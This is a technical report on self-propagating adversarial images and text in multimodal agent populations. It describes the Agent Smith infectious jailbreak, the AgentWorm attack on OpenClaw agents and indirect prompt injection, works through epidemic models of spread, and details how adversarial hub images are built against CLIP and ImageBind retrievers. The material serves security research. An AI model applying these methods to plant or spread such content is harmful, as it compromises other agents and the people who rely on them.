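# Self-propagating adversarial content in retrieval-augmented multimodal agents

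## How multimodal agents store, retrieve and pass on content

Self-propagating adversarial content is text or an image that an attacker has altered so that AI agents retrieve it from their records and send it to other agents, which store it in turn. It spreads without further work by the attacker. In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with a single image in simulated populations of up to a million agents. *AgentWorm* (2026) reported a text attack that spread between unmodified copies of OpenClaw, a released agent program. Both attacks work through features that make agents useful, namely a memory, a way of searching it, and a channel to other agents.

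A multimodal agent is a program built on a model that reads both text and images. It has a memory and can send messages or use tools. OpenClaw is a current example of the wider class of agent programs. According to *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), it connects to several message channels, keeps a memory between sessions, and supports add-on "skills", many of which other users have written.

An agent's store is any collection it retrieves from, such as a knowledge base, an image album or a file of saved messages. The usual name for this arrangement is retrieval-augmented generation. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), define it as a model paired with a separate retrieval system that finds relevant items and places them in the model's input. Developers like it because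 they can change the information available to the model without retraining it, but an attacker who can add to the store can do the same.

### Embeddings and retrieval by similarity

To find an image that fits a sentence, a program usually converts both into embeddings and compares them. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or image, and related items have embeddings that are close together. The retriever embeds a query and returns the stored items whose embeddings are closest to the query's.

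Many image retrievers use CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has two encoders, one for text and one for images, that produce embeddings in the same space. The researchers trained them together on 400 million images with their accompanying text. Each training step takes a batch of N true pairs, scores all N × N possible pairings, and adjusts the encoders so that the N true pairs score higher and the N² − N false ones score lower. Radford and colleagues used a batch size of 32,768, so each step involved more than a billion pairings. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that, as a side effect, two images that people would describe in similar words also end up close to each other.

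The score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. If the program first scales every embedding to length one, the denominator is 1 and the score is the sum of the products of matching entries.

Suppose an agent's query is "a dog on a beach" and its album holds three images. The embeddings in this example are made up and have three entries each, while real CLIP embeddings have hundreds. The query's embedding is (0.80, 0.60, 0.00).

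| Stored image | Embedding | Score against the query |
|---|---|---|
| Dog running on wet sand | (0.60, 0.80, 0.00) | 0.48 + 0.48 + 0.00 = 0.96 |
| City street at night | (0.00, 0.60, 0.80) | 0.00 + 0.36 + 0.00 = 0.36 |
| Bowl of soup | (0.28, 0.00, 0.96) | 0.22 + 0.00 + 0.00 = 0.22 |

The retriever returns the dog. If the album held only the street and the soup, it would return the street, although the street has nothing to do with the query. Because the retriever always returns the highest-scoring image, an attacker's image only has to outscore the others in the album, which makes an attack much easier. If someone altered the soup picture so that its embedding moved to about (0.70, 0.70, 0.14), it would score 0.98 and displace the dog, and a person opening the file could still see soup.

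An altered image that is retrieved for only one query is of little use for spreading, because the attacker does not know what the next agent will search for. The image has to be retrieved for nearly any query, so it must be a hub, which is an item whose embedding lies close to those of very many unrelated queries.

### Altered images, jailbreaks and prompt injection

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a model treat it as the attacker wants. For images, researchers usually limit how much each pixel's colour values can change, which keeps the picture recognisable and makes the change harder for a person to spot. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and a typical limit is 8 or 16 in either direction. Gu and colleagues also tried leaving the picture alone and changing only a thin frame around its edge. More broadly, an adversarial item is any image or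 text altered so that a retriever or model treats it as the attacker wants.

How the attacker finds the right change depends on their access to the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internal parameters and can calculate which way to change each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks these parameters. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, describe two methods for this case. The attacker can build the item against a similar public model in the hope that it also works on the target, or query the target repeatedly and keep the changes that help. They also argue that white-box access to a retriever is realistic, since many systems use public encoders such as CLIP. This argument is sound for the retriever but applies less easily to the language model behind the agent, which is often a commercial product whose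 parameters nobody outside the company has.

The NIST taxonomy defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the system's own user gets around restrictions on what a model will produce. Gu and colleagues use the term more broadly for their "infectious jailbreak", which starts from an image planted in an agent's album and requires no action from the other agents' users.

Prompt injection works because an application joins trusted instructions and untrusted material into one input. In direct injection, the user supplies the hostile text. In indirect injection, the attacker puts it in material that the victim's agent later fetches, such as a document or web page. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) lists files, photos from connected phones and web search results as possible routes into OpenClaw. A planted image that steers an agent is closer to indirect injection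 than to a jailbreak as NIST defines it, though much of the literature on spreading images uses the word "jailbreak".

### The exchange between two agents

Most simulations of how images spread between agents use the exchange that Gu and colleagues designed. Each agent has a multimodal model, a retriever, a text history and an image album. The agents may all run the same model and differ only in their starting images and in a prompt that assigns each a name, gender and personality. Each round, the program randomly splits the agents into questioners and answerers and pairs them off. Each pair then goes through five steps.

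1. The questioning agent writes a plan from its recent chat history. No image is involved yet.
2. Its retriever embeds the plan and selects the album image with the highest cosine similarity.
3. The agent's model reads the image along with the chat history and writes a question. The program sends both image and question to the partner.
4. The answering agent's model reads the image, the question and its own history, and writes a reply.
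5. The program adds the question and reply to both agents' text histories. It adds the image only to the answering agent's album.

Because of the last step, an image can move only from questioner to answerer within an exchange. Gu and colleagues chose this restriction to make spreading harder. But the sender keeps the image in its album, so every successful exchange with a clean partner adds one copy to the population.

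Albums and histories are first-in-first-out queues. When a new entry arrives and the queue is full, the program drops the oldest entry, however often the agent has used it. In the standard set-up, an album holds ten images and a history holds three exchanges. In the undefended system, a carrier loses the adversarial item only when newer entries push it out of the queue.

An agent receives an image only when it answers a question, which happens in half of the rounds on average. An item that has just entered a full album of ten stays there until ten more images have arrived, which takes about twenty rounds. During that time the agent asks about ten questions, and if it retrieves the item every time, it sends the item with each question. If the agent meanwhile answers another agent that carries the item, it receives a fresh copy, and the twenty rounds start again.

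A longer album keeps an adversarial item for more rounds, but it also holds more clean images that may be retrieved instead. Gu and colleagues saw signs of both effects when they varied album length.

Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026) used the same exchange to test a defence in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*. Their attacker has full access to one agent, including its album and chat history, but no direct access to the others, so adversarial content can reach them only through the five steps.

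### What an item needs in order to spread

An adversarial item keeps spreading between agents only if four steps succeed. An agent must store the item, and its retriever must select it from among everything else in the store. The agent must then pass the item on, and the recipient must store it where its own retriever will search. The transmission probability, β, is the chance that a carrier passes the item to a clean partner in one exchange. The recovery probability, γ, is the chance that a carrier loses the item in one round.

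None of the four conditions refers to what the agent says or does. An agent is a carrier if its store contains the item, whether or not its behaviour has changed. It is infected only if it also produces the output the attacker chose. Gu and colleagues model the two separately. In some runs with a very thin altered border, the image kept spreading quickly while few carriers produced the exact target text. Some others produced text close to it, but the researchers counted only exact matches, so the gap between carriers and infected agents may be smaller than reported. Still, anyone watching only for bad output in those runs would have missed most of the carriers.

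Copying is cleanly separate from changing the model's behaviour here because the simulation is designed so that the surrounding program, not the model, forwards whichever image the retriever selected. Where an agent composes its own outgoing message and nothing is attached automatically, an item is passed on only if it causes the model to reproduce it, so copying itself requires a change of behaviour. Spreading text usually has to meet this harder condition.

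The final link, storage by the recipient, is also automatic in the simulation, where every answering agent saves every image it receives. A released agent may discard an attachment, summarise it, or save it somewhere it never searches. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (2026) describes a possible attack chain in OpenClaw in which a compromised tool call writes the attacker's content into the agent's workspace files, and a later session can load it back into the model's input. The paper does not establish how often agents write such content to their files.

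Ordinary poisoning of a store meets only the first two conditions. *MemVenom* (2026) plants image-and-text memories that a web-browsing agent recalls when it meets a particular trigger, and that then steer what the agent does next. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026) starts from images that a user shares in conversation. The attacker alters them imperceptibly, without access to the text channel or to the models involved, and the agent's long-term memory comes out corrupted. Existing memory systems, the paper observes, have no built-in check on whether a retrieved image can be trusted. Attacks of this sort can do lasting damage to one agent, or to everyone who shares its store. But the item stays where the attacker put it, and reaching a second, separate store means doing the work again. (The NIST taxonomy reserves "poisoning" for interference with a model's training. Research on retrieval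 uses the word for planted items in a store, with the model left untouched.)

A self-propagating item also differs from malware that uses a model to plan its attacks. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) built and tested a worm of this kind on an isolated network. The worm is a program that breaks into each machine by a route it has worked out for that machine. A self-propagating item is a piece of data that runs nothing itself and depends on the recipient's software to fetch it and send it on.

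### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical models can be used to calculate, from given values of β and γ, whether the share of carriers grows, levels off or dies out, and they are useful for finding thresholds. They cannot provide the value of β for any particular product, and a model that pairs agents at random may not describe an office full of assistants well.

Retrieval experiments measure how often an item ranks first. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, add an altered image to a collection, query the collection and record the rankings, but no agent sends anything to another. Such experiments can show that the second link is weak, which is important because an item must be retrieved before it can leave the album. They don't test the other links.

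Population simulations run the whole cycle with real models, so researchers can measure transmission instead of assuming it, and can count carriers and infected agents separately. Their weakness is that the researchers write the rules of contact. In the exchange described above, those rules guarantee that forwarding and storage succeed, so the simulation tests only retrieval and the effect on behaviour.

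The image simulations assume that a model will reproduce an item in its own output and that the copy will still work after several hops. Experiments with self-copying text test both assumptions. The results may depend heavily on the model, so those from older models quickly become outdated.

In tests on released software, agents follow the product's rules rather than rules written by the researchers. *AgentWorm* ran OpenClaw's code on a testbed the researchers had built to reproduce the features of the live ecosystem. A successful attack there shows that the software permits spread under those conditions. Evidence of spread among real users has to come from incident reports, which include only what somebody noticed and chose to publish.

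Trials of defences compare the same attack with and without protection, so Ma and colleagues can say how much their method reduces infection in the exchange they simulate. Expecting the same reduction in another system assumes that the system resembles the simulated exchange and that an attacker who knows about the defence could not build an item to get past it.

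## Mathematical models of spread between agents

Whether an adversarial item spreads through a population or dies out depends on how fast carriers pass it on and how fast they lose it. Gu and colleagues model this with a transmission probability β and a recovery probability γ. Their equation has the same form as the SIS (susceptible–infected–susceptible) model, which epidemiologists use for diseases that people can catch again after recovering. Ma and colleagues start from the same equation in their work on defences. The numerical examples below are this report's own calculations unless a source is credited.

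### One round of exchanges

Let c_t be the share of agents that are carriers at the start of round t, in a population of N agents. The program pairs the agents at random, which gives N/2 pairs of one questioner and one answerer. A pair can produce a new carrier only if the questioner has the item and the answerer does not. In a large population this happens with probability c_t(1 − c_t), and the item then passes with probability β. The N/2 pairs therefore create (N/2)βc_t(1 − c_t) new carriers on average. Dividing by N gives the rise in the share of carriers. Over the same round, each carrier loses the item with probability γ, which lowers the share by γc_t. Together:

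$$c_{t+1} = c_t + \frac{\beta}{2}\,c_t(1-c_t) - \gamma c_t$$

The factor of one half is there because only questioners pass images on.

Gu and colleagues add a third parameter, α, the probability that a carrier produces the attacker's chosen output in a given round. The share of infected agents is then αc_t. In the model, α does not affect the spread.

### The threshold and the long-run share

When few agents carry the item, 1 − c_t is close to 1, so each carrier creates about β/2 new carriers per round. In the same round, a fraction γ of existing carriers lose the item. The number of carriers grows if β/2 is larger than γ, so the threshold is β = 2γ. Equivalently, a carrier keeps the item for 1/γ rounds on average and passes it to β/(2γ) other agents in that time, and the item spreads if this number is above one.

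As carriers multiply, more of their questions go to agents that already have the item, and growth slows. It stops when (β/2)(1 − c) = γ, which gives the long-run share:

$$c^* = 1 - \frac{2\gamma}{\beta}$$

With β = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, a lone carrier passes the item to 4.5 others on average, and the share settles near 78%. The starting share makes no difference to where it settles. A population that begins with 95% carriers falls to 78%. (Ma and colleagues write that the infection rate rises monotonically whenever β exceeds 2γ, which is true only below this ceiling.)

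These figures are averages for a large population. An outbreak that starts from one carrier can die out by chance, for example if the carrier loses the item before asking another agent a question. A simple birth-and-death model of the early rounds gives a probability of 2γ/β that such an outbreak dies out, or about 22% with the same rates.

Raising γ to 0.45 puts the population exactly at the threshold. The share of carriers then falls slowly towards zero. If half the population starts as carriers, about 2% still are after 100 rounds, compared with about 0.06% when γ is 0.5. Gu and colleagues propose β ≤ 2γ as the test of a provable defence, but a defence that only just passed it would leave carriers in the population for a long time.

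### How long saturation takes

To get a formula for the whole course of an outbreak, Gu and colleagues treat time as continuous. The difference equation becomes a differential equation, which factors neatly when c* is above zero:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{\beta}{2}\,c(1-c) - \gamma c = \frac{\beta}{2}\,c\,(c^*-c)$$

It follows that the ratio c/(c* − c) grows exponentially at the constant rate r = (β − 2γ)/2. Solving for c gives an S-shaped logistic curve, where c₀ is the starting share:

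$$c_t = \frac{c^*}{1+\left(\frac{c^*}{c_0}-1\right)e^{-rt}}$$

Starting from one carrier, c₀ is 1/N. For large N, the time needed to reach a chosen share c_T is approximately:

$$T \approx \frac{1}{r}\left[\ln N + \ln\frac{c_T\,c^*}{c^*-c_T}\right]$$

The population size N appears only in ln N. While carriers are rare, their number multiplies by about the same factor every round, so growing from 10 to 100 carriers takes as long as growing from 10,000 to 100,000. A larger population therefore goes through more rounds of this growth before clean agents start to become scarce. The rest of the spread takes the same time at any population size.

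For 256 agents with one initial carrier, β = 1 and γ = 0, the closed formula gives 90% carriers after about 15.5 rounds, while iterating the difference equation gives 17 rounds.

| Round | Share of carriers, closed formula | Share of carriers, difference equation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| 8 | 17.6% | 9.4% |
| 12 | 61.3% | 37.4% |
| 16 | 92.1% | 83.2% |
| 17 | 95.1% | 90.2% |

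The continuous version grows faster because a new carrier can start spreading within the same round, which makes early growth a factor of about 1.65 per round instead of 1.5. Agents in the simulations act in rounds, so the difference equation's column is the better guide. The two versions also differ for larger populations. Gu and colleagues calculate that a billion agents need only about 14 more rounds than a million, while the difference equation gives 17, but in both cases making the population a thousand times larger delays the spread very little.

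Gu and colleagues compared their formula with a simulation of 16,384 agents and found a good fit. They chose β and γ as inputs, so the good fit confirms the algebra but cannot show that real agents have constant rates. Their million-agent run doesn't test the logarithm, because it started with 1,024 carriers to save computing time.

### Why constant recovery fails for albums

The equation assumes that agents meet at random, that rates stay constant, and that a carrier's chance of losing the item doesn't depend on how long the carrier has held it. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the rates may change between rounds and treat them as averages. For image albums, this simplification gives a badly wrong ceiling on spread.

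The model and the simulation differ most clearly when an album holds only two images. An agent receives an image in half of the rounds, so the two arrivals needed to push out an older image take about four rounds, which suggests a recovery rate γ of about 0.25. Even with β = 1, the long-run share of carriers should then be no more than 50%. But when Gu and colleagues simulated albums of this size, the share of agents producing the attacker's output passed 90% at around round 23. The share of carriers must have been about as high, since an agent has to hold the attacker's image to produce that output.

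The likely explanation is re-exposure, which the equation does not model. When one carrier questions another in the simulation, the answering agent saves a fresh copy of the item. This hardly matters while carriers are rare, because nearly every arriving image is clean and moves the item closer to removal. Once most agents are carriers, most arriving images are copies of the item, and they replace older copies. The effective value of γ therefore falls as the item spreads.

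A better estimate of the ceiling starts from the album itself. An album of B images holds the last B images that the agent received. If the arrivals are independent, each of them was the item with probability βc, and the agent is clean only if all B were something else. The steady share therefore solves:

$$c = 1-(1-\beta c)^B$$

For two images, the solution above zero is c = (2β − 1)/β². The results are very different from those with constant recovery.

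| β | Long-run share with γ fixed at 0.25 | Long-run share with re-exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 99% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 94% |
| 0.7 | 29% | 82% |
| 0.6 | 17% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

Both versions have the same threshold, β = 1/B, which is 0.5 here, because re-exposure is too rare to matter when there are only a few carriers. The simple model is therefore a fair guide to whether a planted image will start to spread, though it greatly understates how far the image will spread.

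The timing supports this explanation. A round-by-round calculation for the two-image queue, starting with one carrier among 256 agents and β = 1, gives 90% carriers at round 25. The measured figure is about round 23. Chance could explain the difference, since the first few pairings can shift an outbreak by several rounds.

Transmission isn't constant either. If an album holds two images and both are copies of the item, the retriever can only return a copy, so β for that agent is 1. In a longer album with a single copy, the retriever may return one of several clean images instead. An item that outscores most but not all images would therefore become easier to pass on as its copies accumulated.

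A constant γ makes more sense when something outside the exchange removes the item, such as a user who occasionally wipes an agent's memory. *AgentWorm* uses γ this way, to represent human or automated clean-up. But a cleaned agent can pick up the item again from its next contact, so wiping has to outpace transmission across the whole population.

### When agents do not meet at random

The logarithmic time depends on random pairing, which gives every carrier a steady supply of new partners. If 256 agents instead form a ring and each talks only to its two neighbours, the carriers form a single stretch. This stretch grows by at most one agent at each end per round, because carriers inside it can only question neighbours that already have the item. Reaching 90% of the agents then takes at least 115 rounds, compared with 17 under random pairing. On a ring of a million agents, it takes at least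 450,000 rounds.

Contacts between real agents probably have some such structure. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, point to the strongly hierarchical contacts on Moltbook, a social platform for agents. Most models that include contact structure describe the spread of false claims or conventions rather than copied images, but their thresholds are still useful because the mathematics of early growth is much the same.

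Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model a false claim moving through a team of agents with fixed channels. They record the channels in a matrix A, with a 1 wherever one agent's output enters another's input. In each round, every upstream agent that has adopted the claim gets one independent chance β of passing it on, and agents drop the claim at rate δ, which plays the part of γ. Early growth requires:

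$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

Here ρ(A) is the spectral radius, the largest absolute value among the matrix's eigenvalues. It measures how quickly the number of routes through the network grows with each step. If every agent receives messages from k others, ρ(A) is k. In the model of Gu and colleagues, an agent receives messages from half a partner per round on average, so ρ(A) is ½ and the condition becomes β/2 > γ.

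Xie and colleagues fitted their model to observed teams and estimated β at 0.37 where agents exchanged messages in a mesh, 0.67 where one agent sat at the centre, and 0.92 in a layered team. The curves fitted well, but the researchers estimated the rates separately for each layout, so a β measured in one layout may be a poor guide to another. The fitted δ never exceeded 0.025, which means these teams hardly corrected the error.

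#### More contacts, or the same messages shared out

Whether extra connections make spread easier depends on how agents use them. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, compare two cases. In the first, every link carries a fixed amount of exposure, as when an agent sends each message to all its contacts. If q is the chance that an exposed agent adopts the claim and τ is the exposure through one link while the sender is spreading it, the average number of new cases per case in a network with k links per agent is:

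$$R = q\,\tau\,k$$

In simulations of 32 agents with q = 1/3 and τ = 0.12, increasing k from 16 to 30 raised R from 0.64 to 1.20. The share of runs in which at least seven agents adopted the claim rose from 4.6% to 19.6%.

In their second case, each sender divides a fixed total budget b among its contacts. R is qb for any network, because adding links makes each link weaker. Gu and colleagues' exchange fits this case, since an agent asks one partner at a time, however many it could have asked. If agents kept to a fixed list of partners but asked questions equally often, the calculated threshold would still be β = 2γ, but it would somewhat overstate the attacker's chances. Niu and colleagues' equations ignore that a carrier's neighbours are more likely than average to be carriers already, which slows spread around the ring. Even with R held constant, the frequency of outbreaks in their simulations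 varied with the number of links.

They also tested the first case with six copies of xAI's model Grok 4.3. An agent with a planted false claim converted an average of 0.67 neighbours when it had two, 1.33 when it had four, and 1.67 when it had five, which is one third each time. The test confirms little beyond the arithmetic, because the one-third rate followed from the source reliabilities that the researchers chose and stated in the prompts, and the model followed that information in all 420 decisions.

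Cutting links can make agents' collective decisions less accurate. Niu and colleagues calculate that agents with 65% individual accuracy need 16 neighbours to reach 90% accuracy by majority vote, assuming that their errors are independent. If R is already above one with 16 links, no network can both reach this accuracy and keep R below one. Agents built on the same model tend to share errors, so extra links probably improve accuracy less than calculated.

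*AgentWorm*'s projection for OpenClaw uses the first case. It assumes that each agent contacts five others per cycle and multiplies this by the attack's success rate. This gives 4.2 new carriers per carrier per cycle for agents running MiniMax-M2.5 and 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model in the test. With a 5% chance of clean-up per cycle, even the Kimi population levels off at about 95% carriers. At two new carriers per carrier per cycle, wiping every existing carrier once a cycle would not stop the growth, because each would already have passed the item to two others. These results depend on the assumed number of contacts, which is the same for every agent.

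#### Uneven contact

When a few agents have far more contacts than the rest, an item can spread at a lower β. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) uses a standard approximation in which the effective transmission rate becomes:

$$\beta_{\text{eff}} = \beta\,(1+\mathrm{CV}^2)$$

CV is the standard deviation of the number of contacts divided by its mean. If nine agents in ten have 4 contacts and the tenth has 40, the mean is 7.6 and CV² is about 2.0, so the effective rate is three times what it would be if every agent had 7.6 contacts. An item could then spread with a third of the β. The rate rises because well-connected agents are both more likely to receive the item and able to send it to more others. If they received more messages but sent no more than other agents, the factor would disappear, since Niu and colleagues'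 result for fixed budgets also covers uneven networks.

Passaro and colleagues studied where an attacker would place agents in such a network. They simulated 10,000 agents, using response probabilities taken from four language models. The agents started with memories full of past agreement on one of two words, except for a committed group that always used the other word. They measured how large this group had to be to overturn the convention. On the most uneven network, the median size required was 3% of the population when the group held the best-connected positions, 16% when its positions were random, and 35% when it held the least-connected ones. For most of the models, a smaller group could overturn the convention on networks than in randomly mixed populations.

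These percentages don't apply to copied images. An agent in this game chooses its word from a memory of its last five interactions, so its choice usually changes only after repeated exposure. A forwarded image can spread to an agent in one successful exchange, and above the threshold one carrier can be enough to start an outbreak. Well-connected agents should also have an advantage in spreading images, at least where they send more.

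#### One-way hierarchies

Many agent teams pass work in one direction, from an agent that reads web pages to a planner and then to an agent that acts. With no route back, ρ(A) is zero and the condition for growth is never met, but an adversarial item can still travel from the first agent to the last. A threshold for sustained growth is therefore of little use for assessing a short chain in which the attacker only needs to reach the last agent.

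Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, describe this kind of spread without any recovery. Each agent i has a contamination level T_i between 0 and 1, which rises with the average level of the agents directly upstream:

$$T_i(t)=T_i(t-1)+\bigl(1-T_i(t-1)\bigr)\,\bigl(\overline{T}_{\text{up}}(t-1)\bigr)^{p}$$

The exponent p is greater than 1, so weak contamination from upstream has a less than proportional effect. With p = 1.4, the value in one of the researchers' illustrations, an agent with one fully contaminated source among four moves to about 0.14 in the first step. If its sources stay the same, it reaches about 0.79 after ten steps. An agent whose only source is fully contaminated goes to 1 at once. Additional clean sources slow the spread in this model but never stop it, because no agent recovers. Assuming no recovery may be reasonable for a single task that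 ends after a few steps, but less so when users edit agents' memories or memory stores discard old entries.

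## Experiments on making one item match many queries

Forwarding is automatic in Gu and colleagues' exchange, so the transmission probability β is the chance that the adversarial image ranks first in the carrier's album. Experiments on retrieval show how high an attacker can raise that chance. They build on hubness, a property of embeddings that caused problems for search engineers before anyone used it for an attack.

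### Natural hubs

Some items turn up in far too many searches even when nobody has tampered with them, a problem called hubness. *scikit-hubness* (2019), which describes a software package for studying it, mentions odd music recommendations as one result. Researchers measure hubness with the k-occurrence N_k(x), the number of points in a dataset that have x among their k nearest neighbours. Hubs have a count much higher than the average, which is k, and antihubs have a count of zero.

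Hubs arise because a point near the middle of the data has an advantage over other points. If μ is the mean of n queries q_i, the average squared distance from the queries to a stored item x is:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|q_i-x\|^2=\|x-\mu\|^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|q_i-\mu\|^2$$

Only the first term depends on x, so the item closest to the mean is also closest to the queries on average. In two dimensions this advantage is small, because most queries have another item right beside them. In hundreds of dimensions, most items are at similar distances from a query, so a small advantage determines many more rankings. *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification* (2018) also describes this bias as growing with the number of dimensions.

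In *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023), the skewness of the k-occurrences, which is zero for a symmetric distribution, rose from −0.10 to 11.62 as the number of dimensions in artificial data increased. Scaling every point to length one reduced the skewness from 11.62 to 0.37. Cosine similarity, which retrievers such as CLIP use, also ignores length, but *Balance Act* (2023) still found severe hubness across several methods, datasets and tasks that match text with images or video. The difference is probably that the artificial points surrounded the origin evenly, so no direction was more central than any other after scaling, whereas real embeddings lie in a narrow cone, where directions near the middle are more central.

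### Moving an image towards the average query

Zhang and colleagues' attack, first released in December 2024 and since revised, moves an image of the attacker's choice into that middle. The attacker collects n sample queries, embeds them, scales each embedding to length one and takes the average, called the centroid:

$$c=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{q_i}{\|q_i\|}$$

The attacker then looks for a change δ to the image x that brings its embedding E(x + δ) as close as possible to the centroid, while no colour value changes by more than ε:

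$$\max_{\delta}\ \cos\bigl(E(x+\delta),\,c\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Zhang and colleagues adjust the image's pixels in 1,000 small steps. Each step changes the pixels in the direction that raises the cosine similarity, then trims any change that exceeds the limit.

Aiming at one average works for many queries because of a simple identity. For any image embedding g:

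$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(g,q_i)=\|c\|\,\cos(g,c)$$

The centroid's length ‖c‖ depends only on the queries, so the image's average similarity to the queries rises in proportion to its cosine similarity to the centroid. Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026) show in *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP* that no embedding has a higher average cosine similarity to a set of embeddings than their centroid.

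This example uses four made-up queries whose embeddings all have 0.6 as their first entry and otherwise point in different directions. Their centroid is (0.6, 0, 0, 0), which is in the same direction as (1, 0, 0, 0). The correct image for each query shares some of that query's particular direction but also has a large fourth entry, which none of the queries has. For the first query, the correct image is at about (0, 0.50, 0, 0.87), and the other three follow the same pattern. The last column is for an attack that gets only part of the way to the centroid's direction, ending at (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0).

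| Query | Embedding | Correct image | Image exactly at the average | Image near the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog on a beach | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| A bus in the snow | (0.6, −0.8, 0, 0) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| A bowl of noodles | (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| A man reading | (0.6, 0, −0.8, 0) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

An image exactly at the average beats the correct image every time. The less successful image has a mean score of 0.48, consistent with the identity (0.60 × 0.80), and beats the correct image three times out of four, so a high mean score does not guarantee a win on every query.

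Copying a single query would work much less well. An image placed exactly on "a dog on a beach" would score 1.00 for that query but at most 0.36 for the other three, and would rank below the correct image for each of them. Zhang and colleagues saw the same effect in a real encoder. When they aimed the altered image at the most central of their sample queries instead of at the average, it ranked first in 11.8% of searches, compared with 85.1% for the average.

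### The gap between text and image embeddings

In the example, the large fourth entry keeps every correct image at a distance from its caption. Real encoders have a similar separation, called the modality gap. *Mind the Gap* (2022) reported that CLIP puts texts and images in completely separate regions of their shared space, and found the same pattern in models for video, medical images and protein sequences.

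Researchers still disagree about what causes the modality gap. *Mind the Gap* attributes it to the two encoders' embeddings starting in different narrow cones, a separation that training preserves. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) found that a gap appears even when training starts without one, and attributes it to images containing more information than their captions. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes it to CLIP's method of training on matched and mismatched pairs.

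The gap helps the attacker, whatever its cause. Zhang and colleagues measured it in ImageBind, an encoder that handles six kinds of data, including text, images and sound.

| Comparison in ImageBind | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| A caption and the average of all captions | 0.454 |
| A caption and the hub image | 0.392 |
| A caption and its own image | 0.311 |
| A caption and another caption | 0.219 |
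| A caption and a random image | 0.014 |

The hub image is closer to the average caption than ordinary images are to their own captions. By the identity above, no image could have an average similarity to the captions above 0.454, so the attack reached about 86% of that maximum.

*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) notes that most earlier attempts to close the modality gap, one possible defence, made matching between text and images worse. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) tested the simplest method, which shifts all texts and all images towards each other along the line between their averages. They used ten image-classification datasets, where CLIP picks the label closest to an image. Small shifts helped, but larger ones lowered accuracy, and CLIP assigned more and more images to the same few labels. The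 shift changes each label's score by an amount that depends on the label's position along the line, and the labels that gained most tended to become the new hubs. The experiments covered classification, but the same algebra applies to image search, where the shift would favour some stored images over others.

### One image against 25,000 captions

For their main test, Zhang and colleagues used MS COCO, a public collection of captioned photographs. The store held 5,000 images, and the 25,000 queries were their captions, five per image. The attacker saw 100 randomly chosen captions and could change each colour value by up to 16 out of 255. The researchers built 100 hubs this way from different starting images, added them to the store one at a time, and ran all the queries for each.

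With 25,000 queries and 5,000 images, an image ranks first for five queries on average. The strongest natural hub in ImageBind ranked first for 102 queries, while an adversarial hub ranked first for 21,136. The adversarial hub reduced the proportion of queries for which the correct image ranked first from 48.4% to 10.9%. The correct image was still in the top ten for 79.8% of queries, down from 81.0%, because a single hub takes up only one place in the results. A person looking through ten results would lose little, but the agents in Gu and colleagues' simulation retrieve only the first result.

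The attack needs few resources beyond access to the encoder. Using more than 100 sample captions hardly improved the results. With the permitted pixel change halved to 8, the hub still ranked first for 62.8% of queries, and raising the limit to 64 increased this to only 91.5%. Knowing what people search for mattered more. When the attacker replaced MS COCO captions with captions from a video dataset, the hub ranked first for 35.8% of queries. The figure was 10.6% with descriptions of sounds and 4.8% with captions of bird photographs.

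Agents' queries would probably differ from the attacker's samples too. But an album in the simulation holds only ten images. Most of the other nine will be unrelated to the agent's plan, and ImageBind gives an unrelated image and caption an average cosine of only 0.014. The threshold for spread with ten-image albums is a β of about 0.1. Even the hub built from descriptions of sounds, which reached 10.6% against 5,000 competitors, would be just above it. Weak hubs may therefore be able to spread between agents with small albums.

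This inference covers only retrieval. Zhang and colleagues leave the effect on a model's answers to later work. An attacker who also wants to control those answers must use the same limited pixel changes for both retrieval and control, as in Gu and colleagues' combined objective, and may end up with a weaker hub.

### Sound and image-to-image search

Hubs also worked for sound, though less well. In a store of 816 audio clips searched by caption, one altered clip ranked first for 52.2% of queries with ImageBind and 58.0% with AudioCLIP, an encoder for text, images and sound.

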